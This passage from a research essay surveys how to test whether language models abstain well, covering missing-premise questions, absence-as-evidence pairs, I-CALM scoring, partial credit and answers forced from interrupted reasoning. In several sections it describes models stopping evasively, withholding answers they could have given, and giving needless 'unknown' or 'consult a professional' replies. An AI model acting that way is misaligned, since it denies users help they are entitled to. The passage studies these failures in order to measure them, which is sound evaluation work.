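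Short factual questions also miss some of the ways answers mislead people. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Staff graded the replies by hand for accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation surrounding the most sensitive topics. But some chatbots gave outdated information as current, and several presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer may be right for a reader in England and wrong for one in Scotland. To mark it simply right or wrong, a grader has to assume where the reader lives, and the chatbot should have stated that assumption or asked about it. Twenty-two questions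 are too few to rank models precisely, but repeating them daily can catch changes that a one-off test would miss.

### Incomplete questions made by deletion

Researchers often test whether a model notices a missing premise by deleting part of a complete problem. GRIL removed one sentence containing a number. For three of their datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues removed everything before the final question.

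A question such as "How many slices are left?" looks incomplete on its own, and a model could learn to abstain on anything that short. People tend to leave out facts they haven't realised matter, so an incomplete question can read like a normal request, as the one about the dog's dose does. Success on cut-down problems may therefore overstate how well a model would do with real users.

Deletion can also leave a question answerable. The options in a multiple-choice question may give the answer away, or the model may remember the original problem, because GSM8K has been public since 2021. Sadi and colleagues found that models answered 31.8% of their incomplete factual questions correctly. Marking all of these answers as failures to abstain would penalize some good inferences, while accepting them all would reward lucky guesses.

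Researchers could give the incomplete questions to people who haven't seen the originals and drop any that those people solve. Each incomplete question should stay paired with its complete version. A model earns credit for the pair only if it stops on the incomplete question and answers the complete one, so a model that always stops or always guesses earns no credit. Some incomplete questions should come from real requests.

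### When "unknown" is the error

A model tested only on questions with missing facts learns that less information means more caution. But sometimes the absence of a record is the answer. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether any paper at a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. They show it the same list of titles each time, none containing the phrase, and change only the description of the list.

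| What the list is | Right answer |
|---|---|
| The top 20 results of a keyword search | Unknown |
| The official index of the whole conference | No |
| The official index of the main track only | Unknown |

The model can say "no" only if the list is complete and covers everything the question asks about. The third list is complete, but it leaves out the other tracks. The same applies when a patient's condition isn't on a drug's list of contraindications. "Unknown" is a safe answer if the list is an excerpt, but if the list is complete for that purpose, "unknown" leaves out information the doctor could have used.

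Min and colleagues built 2,500 matched pairs of this kind and 533 sets of three from real conference proceedings and drug labels. They report two error rates. Over-closure means answering "no" when the evidence is incomplete, and under-closure means answering "unknown" when the evidence is enough to settle the question. A model that always answers "unknown" has no over-closure and 100% under-closure. It gets half the answers in the matched pairs right, but never both answers in a pair.

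Models from three families made both errors. When the text only implied how much a source covered, they often recognised complete sources but also tended to treat partial ones as complete. Changing the prompt mostly exchanged one error for the other, so a test can't assume that more abstention is better, even in a model known for guessing. When the researchers asked the models to write out what the question covered, what the evidence covered and whether one contained the other, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence.

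### Justified and evasive stops

"I don't know" looks the same whether the model lacks the answer or is avoiding the effort. *I-CALM* (2026) describes one way to tell these cases apart. Its prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. A model that abstains must still give its best guess and its confidence in it.

Under these terms, a model should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 70%. If its best guesses after abstaining are right 90% of the time, it has been withholding answers it should have given. If they are right 30% of the time, most of the stops were probably justified. A low average can still include some questions the model knew well, so the guesses should be sorted by confidence, as in a coverage curve.

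A weakness of this method is that a model that has already written "I don't know" may then give a worse guess than it could have. Collecting the guesses in a separate run that forbids abstention would be safer, though the model may then produce different answers.

When a question leaves out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight, stopping is better than guessing, even if the guess turns out to be right. The grader should therefore check whether the model named the missing fact, not whether its best guess was correct. "I need her weight" passes, while "please consult a professional" doesn't. The strictest check is to supply exactly what the model asked for and see whether it can finish. This would catch a model that asks for the dog's breed instead of her weight, which GRIL's automatic reply would miss.

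### Credit for partial work

Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit to a model that completes three of four steps correctly and then stops. *AbstentionBench* also doesn't distinguish that model from one that does no work, because it counts partial answers as abstention. For example, the reply "multiply her weight in kilograms by 5" scores the same as "I don't know".

HALT's measures of correctness and completeness are a better start, but they count every fragment equally. A model could raise its completeness score by restating the question and working through the routine steps. The referees in the second First Proof test saw a similar problem in proofs that were meticulous about the easy parts but vague about the hard ones.

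Too much credit also encourages stopping early. Suppose a partial answer is worth v points, a complete right answer 1 and an error −λ. If p is the chance that the finished answer is right, finishing is better than stopping only when p − λ(1 − p) > v, or

p > (λ + v)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a partial answer worth 0.3 points raises the confidence the model should have before finishing from 50% to 65%. A partial answer worth 0.9 points raises it to 95%.

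One way to set v is to measure how much the partial answer helps. A researcher could give it to people who have the missing fact and compare their results with those of people who start from nothing. The rule for the dog's dose would score well, since anyone who can weigh the dog can finish the calculation. The first three steps of a proof might be worth very little if nobody can supply the fourth. This method takes more work than counting fragments, but a sample of replies would be enough to set v for each type of task.

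Errors in long answers raise the same difficulty. If any false statement makes a whole biography count as wrong, a biography with one mistake in twenty facts scores the same as one with twenty mistakes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that considering degrees of hallucination would be natural here. Scoring each claim separately solves the problem, provided that an early error also counts against the later steps that rely on it.

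### Answers taken from interrupted runs

A researcher can also stop a model from outside by cutting off its reasoning after a set number of tokens and making it answer. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) used this method on multiple-choice questions in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*. After each cut, they measured the probability the model gave each option and took the most probable option as its answer.

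Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% without reasoning on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. It scored 60.0% when its reasoning was cut off after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.8% when allowed to finish. The interrupted reasoning contained useful information, because replacing it with reasoning from another question lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points.

But such answers don't show whether the model would have stopped by itself, because the researcher made it choose one of the listed options and didn't let it abstain. The sliding-ladder example from *AbstentionBench* has a similar problem, since the test program added "Final Answer:" to a trace full of doubt.

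Combining finished and interrupted answers in one score can mislead in another way. In a separate experiment, Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer. With a limit of 512 tokens, combined accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.5%, while the share of questions that the model finished and got right rose much more, from 18.2% to 31.9%. Someone who receives only finished answers would notice the larger gain. The combined score mostly matters to someone who would use whatever the model had when it reached the limit.

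Some of the improvement came from better reasoning. Among pairs of runs in which neither had finished, the instruction still raised accuracy by 2.7 points. With OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, a lower effort setting was 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high effort cut off at the same length. At 512 tokens, however, most of that advantage came from finishing sooner. High effort could be more accurate when it was allowed to finish.

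Comparing only unfinished runs introduces a bias, because runs on easy questions finish first. After 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs on GPQA Diamond were unfinished, presumably those on hard questions. Early wrong answers also often had high probability, so a program that stops a model as soon as one option is far ahead will sometimes stop it on a wrong answer.

### The minimum a fair test would report

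A leaderboard can still rank models by one number if it states the penalty used to calculate that number. To show whether a model stops well, the leaderboard would also have to publish at least the following.

| Measure | Problem it exposes |
|---|---|
| Right, wrong and unanswered, as shares of all questions, with safety refusals separate | A model that gains right answers by making more errors |
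| Results on matched pairs, where one version needs an answer and the other needs a stop | Constant guessing or constant abstention |
| Scores at several penalties, with the rule stated and unstated | A ranking that depends on one price for errors, or a model that ignores the price |
| Accuracy at equal coverage | A cautious model that looks more knowledgeable than it is |
| The share of stops that name what is missing, and the accuracy of best guesses after other stops | Evasion |
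| Correctness and completeness of partial answers, and the final result once the missing fact arrives | Stopping too soon, or in a way that nobody can build on |
| Finished and forced answers, separately | A commitment that the test itself produced |
| The grader's agreement with people, for each type of reply and each kind of model | Differences that come from the grader |

Most of these figures come from the same set of replies. Only the stated penalties, the best guesses and the follow-up with the missing fact need extra runs. A few hundred questions would be enough for a first estimate.
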